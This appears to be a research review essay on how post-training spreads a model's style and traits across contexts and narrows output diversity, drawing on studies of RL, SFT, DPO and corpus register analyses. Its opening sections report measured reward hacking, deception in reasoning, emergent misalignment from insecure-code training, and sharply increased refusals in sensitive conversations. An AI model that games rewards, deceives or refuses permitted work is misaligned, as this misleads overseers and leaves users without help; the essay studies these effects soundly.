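### Rewarding good behavior in health conversations

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used RL to test whether beneficial behavior trained in one subject would spread to others. They trained two models, both much closer to a commercial product, with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard mix of RL data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mix with health conversations and rewarded beneficial behavior in them.

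The second model scored higher on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. Some of the gains were on tasks far from medicine. On coding tasks that have no honest solution, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

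In a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the effect of the reward separately from that of the data. They used a broader set of conversations, covering twelve domains such as law and creative writing. When they rewarded fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. None did when they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. Few other experiments change only what the grader rewards, and this one is strong evidence that what a grader rewards can affect behavior well outside the conversations it scores.

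A skeptic could object that the model had merely become more cautious. If it learned to hedge and refuse, and if graders give credit for hedges, its scores would rise everywhere without any improvement in judgment. Jagadeesh and colleagues reply that, on health questions, the gains were especially large for factual accuracy, avoiding errors and clinically appropriate guidance. They also checked refusals. (Both replies concern the model trained on the broader set, not the one trained only on health.)

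Refusals did increase, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only answers where neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. So refusals can't explain most of the improvement.

This is better evidence about refusals than about hedging, because an answer with three extra caveats doesn't count as a refusal. The rewarded traits could have changed style in either direction, since making assumptions and uncertainty visible encourages caveats, while providing high practical value within tight limits on length and format discourages them. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no measure of length, layout or tone, so we can't tell whether the model's style spread along with its honesty.

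Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% of answers in everyday chat, and from 7% to 40% in an evaluation of conversations with users who might come to rely on the model emotionally. Some of those refusals may well be right, but the increase shows that a reward on 5% of the training data can change how a model comes across in delicate conversations.

### Longer answers to easy questions

*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) measured how a feature of style spread during RL. Training on hard problems made a model's answers longer on easy problems that it could already solve. These answers also contained more words of reflection and more repeated phrases, neither of which helps with an easy problem. The effect was greatest when the training set contained only hard problems.

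The reward in this case depended only on whether the answer was right. Long reasoning presumably helps on hard problems, so RL made it more common there. Once every attempt at an easy problem is correct, all of them earn the same reward, and nothing favors the shorter ones. The model then learns mostly from the hard problems, and the long reasoning it learns there carries over to the easy ones, just as the trained trait carried over to the ungraded letters in the toy model.

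This is probably the clearest laboratory evidence that RL can spread a style to prompts where nothing rewards it. The spread is modest, since an easy problem and a hard one are much more alike than a question about a fever and one about a birthday. No grader was biased toward long answers, so a developer could audit every grader for length bias, find none, and still end up with a long-winded model.

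### Side effects on other traits

Rewarding a model for one trait can also change its other traits. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, SFT and RL, and measured all the other traits each time. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait.

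Some side effects were unexpected and undesirable. SFT for cooperation made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and SFT for virtue ethics made them more spiteful.

The persona selection model implies that people could often guess such side effects beforehand. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict them, and its predictions for SFT had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results. Known correlations between human personality traits did about as well, at 0.32. Both were better than chance but left most of the pattern unexplained. The results of SFT on the other two models were much better predictors, at 0.71.

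The side effects of SFT and RL toward the same trait also correlated at only 0.42. If training simply selected a character who has the trait, the two methods should have more similar side effects. Hunter and colleagues take this as a challenge to the strong form of the persona selection model. But the effects of a system prompt telling a model to show a trait predicted the side effects of SFT fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. So training does seem to draw partly on the model's existing associations between traits.

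They also noticed that some changes occurred whatever the training target was, and they call these changes drift. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved behavior back toward the base model, which resembles the forgetting that may affect experiments on emergent misalignment. In a study of style, if a model's poems change after training on medical answers, the researcher should check whether training on something unrelated would have changed them in the same way.

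### Whether training flattens the response to personas

If post-training pulled every character toward one default, a trained model should respond less than its base model when a prompt gives it a persona. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They gave a model two prompts that differed in one attribute of a person, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how far the attribute shifted the log-odds of the model's choice between two answers to a question. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each with a base model and a trained version.

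Training did not always make responses more uniform. After training, the average effect of an attribute ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

In the three families where Zhou and colleagues could separate the stages of training, a single multiplier for all attributes described the step from SFT to DPO fairly well, leaving 22% to 31% of the error that would come from assuming no change. For the step from the base model to SFT, it left 63% to 97%. SFT therefore changed some attributes more than others, while DPO mostly scaled them all together.

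This is evidence against the idea that post-training leaves a model with only one character. It is much weaker evidence about register, because the models only chose between answer A and answer B. Two personas, such as a cautious retiree and a reckless entrepreneur, could disagree on every question and still explain their answers in the same style.

A stronger response to a persona isn't necessarily richer. Zhou and colleagues also compared models with human survey data. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more to personas matched real groups of people less well. Adjusting the models' confidence removed most of this disadvantage, which suggests that the trained versions' responses were often exaggerated.

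Costa and Vicente found more extreme exaggeration after harmful training. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different characters. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Across the four model families, insecure code increased the differences between the characters' average answers by 70%. But each character also answered less consistently when asked the same question again, and in Qwen3 the internal representations of the characters varied along fewer directions. A measure of how much a model's personas differ could therefore rise while the personas lose nuance.

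### What small models and single traits leave untested

The experiments on system prompts used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues used models with up to 14 billion. A much larger model might be better at telling contexts apart, which would keep habits in the contexts where they were trained. But it might also have a more settled default persona that influences everything it writes. Hunter and colleagues included a model with 120 billion parameters and found similar side effects in large and small models, but they didn't test spread between contexts. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the most realistic models but didn't measure style.

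Experiments that teach one trait at a time also don't test how rewards combine. A commercial model learns from many graders, and several may favor the same style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed number of harmful examples over more domains made broad misalignment worse. If layout behaves the same way, five graders that each favor headings in their own subject could produce a more general habit than one grader that favors them five times as often. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested it with headings.

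The largest gap is in the contexts, which these experiments vary through system prompts. Zhao and colleagues point out that a context can also be implicit, for instance in the way a user frames a request or in the earlier turns of a conversation. Register usually depends on implicit context. When a user asks for a birthday rhyme, the model has to recognize the genre from the request, because the system prompt doesn't mention it. A habit could spread across every system prompt in these experiments and still not spread to another genre, because a poem looks so different from an explanation. It could also spread between genres easily.

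## Measurements of lost diversity after training

After post-training, a language model's answers to the same prompt are usually much more alike than its base model's. In Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at every stage of training, only about a third of the original variety remains at the end. It is less clear whether answers to different prompts also become more alike, as they would if a model had one style for everything. Few researchers have measured this, and the usual measures capture wording and meaning rather than layout or tone.

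### How the measures work

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the same birthday rhyme sixteen times and wants to score the variety of the replies. The simplest method counts distinct word sequences, typically runs of one to five words. Longer texts repeat more sequences by chance, so Kirk and colleagues use a corrected score:

U / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T])

Here T is the total number of sequences in the replies, U is the number of different sequences, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from the vocabulary. The score depends only on wording, so it doesn't measure how much the ideas in the replies vary.

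Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much replies differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each reply into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of replies. Some studies also use another model to judge how often sentences from different replies contradict or imply each other.

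Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) explains, a score of m means that a set is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. To compute it, the researcher puts the similarity of every pair of n answers into an n-by-n matrix and divides the matrix by n. Its eigenvalues λ then add up to one, like shares of a whole, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the score as

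Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Say a model writes four rhymes. Two are identical rhymes about a dragon, two are identical rhymes about a runaway cake, and the dragon and the cake have a similarity of zero. The matrix is

| | Dragon | Dragon | Cake | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dragon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The similarity matrix divided by four has two eigenvalues of ½ and two of zero. The sum −Σ λ log λ is log 2, so the score, which is its exponential, is 2. Eight rhymes of each kind would give the same score. With three rhymes about dragons and one about cake, the nonzero eigenvalues would be ¾ and ¼, and the score would fall to about 1.75 because the second kind of rhyme is rarer.

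Answers to the same prompt are always related because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. If sixteen answers contained sixteen different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi Score would be only about 3.9. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for counting their ideas.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

The argument about whether RLHF causes mode collapse goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus. It described an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same reply to many odd questions and strongly favored 97 when asked for a random number. Janus blamed RLHF, but later learned that OpenAI had not used it on that model. A later OpenAI model trained with RLHF had no such bias toward 97.

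Kirk and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. RLHF made repeated summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning than they were after SFT, but made no clear difference on the measure of logical diversity.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, to measure across-prompt diversity. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the gap was much smaller than among summaries of a single post. The logical measure again showed no meaningful difference. The same pattern appeared in a second family of models at several sizes. They took this as evidence that RLHF can bias a model toward "text of a specific style or 'mode'" whatever the input, and believed they were the first to demonstrate it rigorously.

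The researchers tested whether the reward model's preferences alone could explain the drop in diversity. Instead of training on the reward, they sampled sixteen summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries were at least about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output, and GPT-4, used as a judge, rated them better than the RLHF model's. A high reward therefore didn't require similar summaries, and the loss of diversity came from how RL optimized the reward. However, choosing from sixteen is weak selection, and the same preferences might have reduced variety if the researchers had chosen from thousands.

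The result is a real case of narrowing across prompts, but only within one genre, summaries, and the drop could come from a few stock openings. Kirk and colleagues also ran early tests on models that follow a wide range of instructions and saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that their measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, didn't work well on long answers.

A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and made repeated summaries of the same post even more alike, although it should have kept the model closer to its more varied SFT state.

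### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues give a much more detailed account of when variety disappears. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The Think models reason step by step before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Six other models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to RL. The table gives the change at each stage in mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over all tasks:

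| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL directly on the base model | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think models learned from about 2.3 million answers by two teacher models, and the Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million answers from a wider set of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data affects when variety disappears, and they advise developers to use more than one or two teachers.

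But the Instruct line starts from the Think model after SFT, which had 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct SFT raised that to 62%, so the 38% loss in the table reflects a partial recovery from a 62% loss. Nobody knows how much variety the Instruct SFT data would have removed if applied directly to the base model. The recovery does show that further SFT can restore some variety.

DPO reduced diversity by 23% in the Instruct line and 4% in the Think line. A GPT model had judged some of the Instruct pairs, so this stage resembles a behavioral evaluation, and a preference for one style could have caused part of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the Think models had little diversity left to lose.

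The 93% for direct RL is an average that includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six models lost about half of their variety, while two that had trained for longer kept nearly all of it. These models learned mainly from rewards for mathematics, code and checkable instructions. On story prompts they kept all of the base model's variety, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so they had apparently learned nothing about stories from the rewards. Rewarding a warm or thorough manner might affect variety quite differently.

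These models' answers became less varied in meaning, though not in wording. On story prompts, the final Think model's mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Base models tend to repeat themselves within an answer, which may explain part of the rise.

On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. Embedding distance can't show whether the model now presents a single view or reliably gives the same balanced summary, which a neutrality evaluation would reward.

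These figures all come from models with seven billion parameters, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models generally write less varied stories.

### Removed errors and genuine narrowing

A model can also lose variety by making fewer mistakes, and this loss is desirable. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so a model that makes fewer errors will give more similar answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the final Think model 93%.

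Karouzos and colleagues separate genuine narrowing from the removal of errors by computing the mean embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. Suppose training lowers the first figure from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10. The distance falls by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among the correct answers, so half of the loss is genuine narrowing and the other half comes from removing errors.

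For six tasks whose answers a program can check, researchers could separate the loss of variety among correct answers from the removal of wrong ones. Lost variety among correct answers made up 83% of the total loss for instruction following, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Whether training destroys variety or mostly removes mistakes therefore depends on the task.

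Instruction following is the most open-ended of the six, because the program checks conditions such as format and leaves the content open. The high share there suggests that most of the narrowing in letters, rhymes and stories is genuine too. But no program can check whether a story is correct, and a bad story is in some ways like an error. A model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably in stories few people would want to read.

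The same problem affects another experiment, in which Karouzos and colleagues suppressed step-by-step reasoning in the Think models to see whether it caused the uniformity. They report that this didn't restore variety, but in their detailed results for summaries of Reddit posts, the final model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Suppressing the reasoning also made the model much worse at summarizing news articles, so the regained variety may consist largely of poor summaries.

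### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim about uniformity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which compared repeated answers from one model as well as answers from different companies' models. The study collected 26,000 real open-ended requests to a chatbot, had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each, and compared the answers by embedding. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

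Different models sometimes used the same words. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though they came from one developer and probably shared much of their training.

In the paper's main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

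In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with 15 mostly newer models and used a language model to label what each of 750 answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4% and weavers in 13.6%, and an answer could contain more than one image. In the original researchers' data, which included 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many less common ones, rather than two clusters.

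The correction doesn't make the models look especially creative. Much of the tail came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the results for time exaggerate the problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection concerns the similarity threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to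 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers defined different ideas.

Of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, 61.2% passed 0.8 even under sampling settings meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so shared wording and subject matter can't explain everything. We can also make a rough estimate of how often the models really repeated an idea. Even if every pair with the same idea passed the threshold, 43% to 52% of the pairs would have to share an idea to bring the total to 61.2%. The true share would be higher if some pairs with the same idea fell short. (The two rates come from different sampling settings, so this is only a guide.)

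Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the remedy must come from training, since rewording the request raised the measured variety. They argue that nobody can call the models' answers unusually uniform without knowing how varied people's answers would be, though they don't claim that the models are diverse. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, for example, and a crowd of human writers might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

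### A comparison with human answers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supply a human baseline. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which volunteers had written answers, and had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarities were:

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
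| One model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The first and last rows aren't fairly comparable, because nobody can ask the same person a question fifty times and get independent answers. One person might repeat a favorite idea as often as a model does. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many people consult the same model, whereas they hear from many different people. This is a good argument about the effect on society, but a weaker one about whether a model is less varied than a writer.

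Comparing different models with different people is fairer than comparing one model with many people. It reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.093, and the smaller gap appears in 12 of the 13 languages. This is probably the best evidence that models are collectively more uniform than people. But each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the 0.200 gap. Davey and colleagues didn't report the same check for the 0.093 gap, so length or a shared chatbot format could explain some of it.

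Basque was the only language in which human answers were more alike than the models'. The smallest models often produced incoherent text in languages such as Basque and Japanese, and incoherent text counts as highly diverse. Rambling may likewise inflate a base model's diversity score, which would exaggerate the apparent loss after training.

Separately trained models resemble one another more than people do, and this may be because their developers use similar graders. But the models also learn from overlapping text, and sometimes from each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but do not determine which is responsible.

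### Whether the measures register style

Most of these figures measure how much responses to the same prompt differ, so they are weak evidence about whether a model's style is uniform across prompts. Applying the same measures across prompts wouldn't help, because the embeddings seem to capture very little of a model's style.

Schaeffer and colleagues incidentally tested whether the embedding picks up each model's own habits. Two answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. If the embedding picked up those habits, the same-model figure should have been clearly higher. The models might instead all have nearly the same style, but then we would expect both figures to be well above zero, unless the embedding hardly responds to style.

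*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that the usual measures of diversity can also miss uniformity in kinds of content. Supervised fine-tuning made models' teaching materials more varied by these measures, reducing embedding similarity by 20.6%. But although the wording and numbers had changed, 96% of the mathematics problems after post-training still asked the student to compute something or to construct something, which were two of the nine task types.

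Embeddings designed to represent style separately from content are better suited to the question. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used them on fiction. They cut off human stories after 40% to 90% of the text and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model write the rest: the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and RL. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and a website where anyone can publish. The human authors' styles differed considerably, and the magazine's stories were very different in style from the other two groups.

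Li and colleagues measured how much the three groups differed in style, using a distance between sets of embeddings that is zero when the sets have the same distribution. This distance was more than 90% smaller for the final model's continuations than for the human endings. Even with at least two-fifths of each story to imitate, the model ended a *New Yorker* story and an amateur one in much the same style. Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing that a model writes in one style instead of the several that people use.

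The figure compares the final model with people, so it includes any diversity the base model had already lost. On another measure, how unevenly a story moves between topics, the base model's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories were 8% less uneven than the human endings. The gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% in the final model. The base model saw only the story, while the later models were given a chat-format instruction to continue it, so the format could explain part of the change at SFT. All of the texts were fiction, so the results don't show whether a model would use the same style in other genres, such as contracts.

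### What part the graders played

Few of these studies isolate the effect of a reward, and none isolates the effect of a behavioral evaluation. Kirk and colleagues came closest, because they compared models with and without RL on a learned reward, but their reward model scored the overall quality of summaries rather than a trait such as warmth. In the Olmo studies, both the method and the data changed between stages. *Artificial Hivemind* and its multilingual successor mostly compare finished models, whose developers used many graders at once.

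Jiang and colleagues examined graders separately from the models they train. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and model judges. The graders agreed with people less well on answers that people rated about equally. Even faint arbitrary preferences among such answers can cause mode collapse. However, correlations almost always fall when the items are similar in quality, because small errors then matter more, so the drop alone doesn't show that the graders share a consistent preference for one style.

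*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* describes a failed DPO training run on pairs that contrasted human feedback on essays with a model's feedback. The training loss collapsed almost at once because the two kinds of feedback differed so much in style that the model being trained could tell them apart without learning anything about their content. Developers of a behavioral evaluation would face the same risk if the answers they preferred had a recognizable style.

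## Corpus studies of whether models still vary their register

Language models still change register with the task. Corpus studies mostly find that models write denser, more noun-heavy prose than people do in the same genre, but a model can do that and still vary its style between genres as much as people do. There is less evidence that models' genres have become more alike, and in the most direct test the result depended on how the researchers worded the request.

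### Biber's dimensions

Corpus linguists study register by counting grammatical features, most of which an embedding of a text's meaning misses. Their standard method is multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. Biber counted 67 features, such as nouns, past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns, in texts from 23 registers. Many of these counts rise and fall together. For example, texts with many verbs like "assume" and "believe" also tend to have many present-tense verbs and few nouns. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds such groups, reduced the features to six dimensions:

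| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational, as in reports |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation ("over there") | Explicit about what it refers to |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in live speech | Tightly integrated |

To score a text, a researcher converts each feature's count into standard deviations above or below the average of a reference collection, then adds the values for features at the high end of the dimension and subtracts the values for those at the low end. Suppose the first dimension had only three features: verbs like "believe" and present-tense verbs at the high end, and nouns at the low end. An email 2 standard deviations above average in verbs like "believe", 1 above in present-tense verbs and 1.5 below in nouns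 would score 2 + 1 − (−1.5) = 4.5. The real first dimension has many more features, so scores can reach the tens.

### Shifted registers and lost range

A model can differ from people on a dimension in two ways that are easy to confuse. Take some invented scores on the first dimension:

| | Conversation | Reports | Range | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +20 | −15 | 35 | |
| Model A | +10 | −25 | 35 | −10 |
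| Model B | −12 | −16 | 4 | −16.5 |

Model A writes everything more informationally than people do, but its conversation is still as different from its reports as theirs is. Model B writes both in nearly the same register. The difference lies in how the shifts compare:

model's range = human range + (shift in conversation − shift in reports)

Model B's remaining range is 35 + (−32 + 1) = 4. The average shift can't show this narrowing, because a model that scored +3.5 and −31.5 would have the same average shift and keep the full range of 35.

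In a plot of each model text's score against the score of the matching human text, the points for model A lie along a line parallel to the diagonal, while those for model B lie along an almost flat line.

### Models that continue human texts

The broadest study to use these dimensions is *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, which covers 16 models. As Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) explain in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, the English part uses 500 samples of British writing from many genres. Each model received the first 500 words of a sample, and the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) were also told to continue "in the same manner and style". The researchers compared the model's continuation with the human one.

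Most models shifted toward informational, explicit and non-abstract writing. They imitated the narrative dimension and the sixth dimension fairly well. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text. In a memoir about hope, the human author and the Llama base model both continued in a plain, reflective voice, while GPT-4.5 imitated it poorly, writing that hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

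The benchmark's scores average over genres, so they measure shifts and can't show a loss of range. The plots of individual texts are more informative, and Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* lets readers open one for every model and dimension. Four comparisons in the paper bear on range:

- **davinci-002**, an OpenAI base model, shifted its texts without any strong effect of genre, much like model A.
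- **GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's long system prompt** wrote quite differently from GPT-3.5 with a minimal prompt, but the shift was about the same for every type of text. The default persona therefore seems to have moved the whole range without flattening it.
- **GPT-3.5's chat and completion modes** provided the result mentioned earlier, that instruction tuning changed fiction much more than press or academic prose. But the completion version was also instruction-tuned, so the comparison is between two tuned models.
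- **Llama 3.1 Instruct** failed completely on some texts, which crowded together at around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth.

The fiction result could mean either a wider or a narrower range. The paper describes fiction, which is usually at the opposite end from informational genres, as becoming "even more skewed". This suggests that fiction moved further from press writing, which would widen the range, but the paper doesn't calculate the distance between genres before and after.

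The clustered Llama texts are this study's best evidence of lost stylistic range, because human texts with different scores led to continuations with nearly the same score. But this happened with only some texts, and not with the base version of the same model. The clustering could reflect a narrow default register, or the model may have performed the wrong task, since chat models often analyze or summarize a text they should continue.

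How well a model imitates depends on the language as well as on tuning. The shifts were much larger in Czech than in English, and the best model's Czech score was about as bad as the worst English scores. Part of that gap comes from how the score is calculated, since the Czech score combines eight dimensions. Models also see far less Czech than English in training, so they probably have fewer examples to imitate.

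The paper also summarizes earlier research as showing that there is no single "AI language"; ChatGPT and Gemini, for instance, have distinct default styles. Scientific American likewise describes chatbots as having idiolects, the linguist's term for one person's habits of language. These are differences between models, though, and each model could still use its own style for everything.

### Participles, nominalizations and "tapestry"

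In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used a similar method with more texts and fewer models. They started with 12,000 human texts in six categories, from academic articles to podcast transcripts, and had six models continue each text for 500 words. They built a second collection of the same size to check the results.

The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. GPT-4o used them most, at 5.3 times the human rate, as in its description of a wrestler who, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations as humans did. These are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

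These rates pool all the genres, so they are compatible with either kind of change. Suppose people use 4 participial clauses per 1,000 words in fiction and 1 in speech. A model that multiplies both rates by 5.3 uses 21.2 and 5.3, so the gap between its genres is wider than in human writing and speech. A model that uses 13.25 in both has the same overall rate but doesn't distinguish the genres. The pooled rates alone therefore don't establish Reinhart and colleagues' conclusion that models don't vary their language with context as people do, though it may well be right.

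Reinhart and colleagues' evidence on vocabulary is more suggestive of a uniform style. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Such words are normal in a novel, but GPT-4o used them across many genres, including some where readers would find them odd. A few literary words can spread across genres, as mentions of goblins spread in OpenAI's models, while the grammar of each genre stays distinct.

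*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) breaks down results by genre, using 100 texts from each of the six categories in the same collection. For each text, a program used embeddings designed to ignore content to pick whichever continuation, the human one or GPT-4o's, was closer in style to the opening. Guessing would pick the human continuation 50% of the time. The program picked it for every podcast transcript, 95% of the film and television scripts, 70% of the fiction and 55% of the academic texts.

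GPT-4o matched the style of academic prose almost as well as the original author did, but never matched that of speech. A model that pulled every genre toward academic writing would produce this pattern, because it would change conversation a lot and reports very little. But the test doesn't show the direction of the mismatch. Transcripts also have quirks, such as false starts and odd punctuation, and a model that tidied these up would be easy to detect even if its output still sounded like speech.

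The shift toward impersonal prose also appears when models edit. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked to make minimal edits to essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Human editors typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

### Prompts that only describe the task

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* objects that a continuation prompt already contains the register, so a model only has to continue it. This makes the test easier than ordinary use, in which someone asks for a birthday rhyme without supplying the first half. Any loss of range should show most clearly when the prompt only names or describes the task.

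*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this kind. It compares 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with ChatGPT-3.5's texts on the same topics. It replaces Biber's original dimensions with new ones derived from the frequencies of 27 function words such as "the", "not" and "that", which depend little on topic.

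Their test statistic converts easily into a probability. With 50 texts of each kind there are 2,500 possible pairs of an essay and an entry, and the statistic counts the pairs in which the essay scores higher. Dividing by 2,500 gives the chance that a random essay outscores a random entry, which is 50% if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable. On the main dimension, the results were:

| Writer | Request for the essay | Chance that the essay scores higher |
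|---|---|---|
| Students and Wikipedia editors | | 98% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | "Pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay" | 52% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | "Write a college argumentative essay" | 93% |

ChatGPT resembled model B when given the first request. Its essays and Wikipedia articles were indistinguishable on this dimension, and both were closer to human Wikipedia articles than to human essays. When given the second request, it looked more like model A. Its essays resembled human Wikipedia articles, and its Wikipedia articles were even more extreme. Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT's registers remained less distinct than the human ones in both cases.

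A small change of wording restored most of the separation, so the earlier results are hard to explain as a simple inability to read what a situation calls for. The model could evidently write in two registers, but the first pair of requests didn't bring out the difference. The second pair may have worked better because it named the genres more precisely, as an "argumentative" essay and a "Wikipedia" article. This sensitivity to wording is still a problem for users, who rarely test two versions of a request.

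Even when the two registers merged, the essays and the entries each remained about as varied as their human counterparts. The middle half of ChatGPT's essays spanned 1.23 on the main dimension, compared with 1.62 for the students' essays, but 2.07 on the second dimension, compared with 1.63 for the students'.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* covers more registers and newer models. Seven instruction-tuned models wrote conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and news, using prompts that described the situation. The prompt for a conversation, for example, gave the speakers' ages, occupations, location and topic. The study then measured how far the distribution of Biber's features in the models' texts was from the distribution in human texts.

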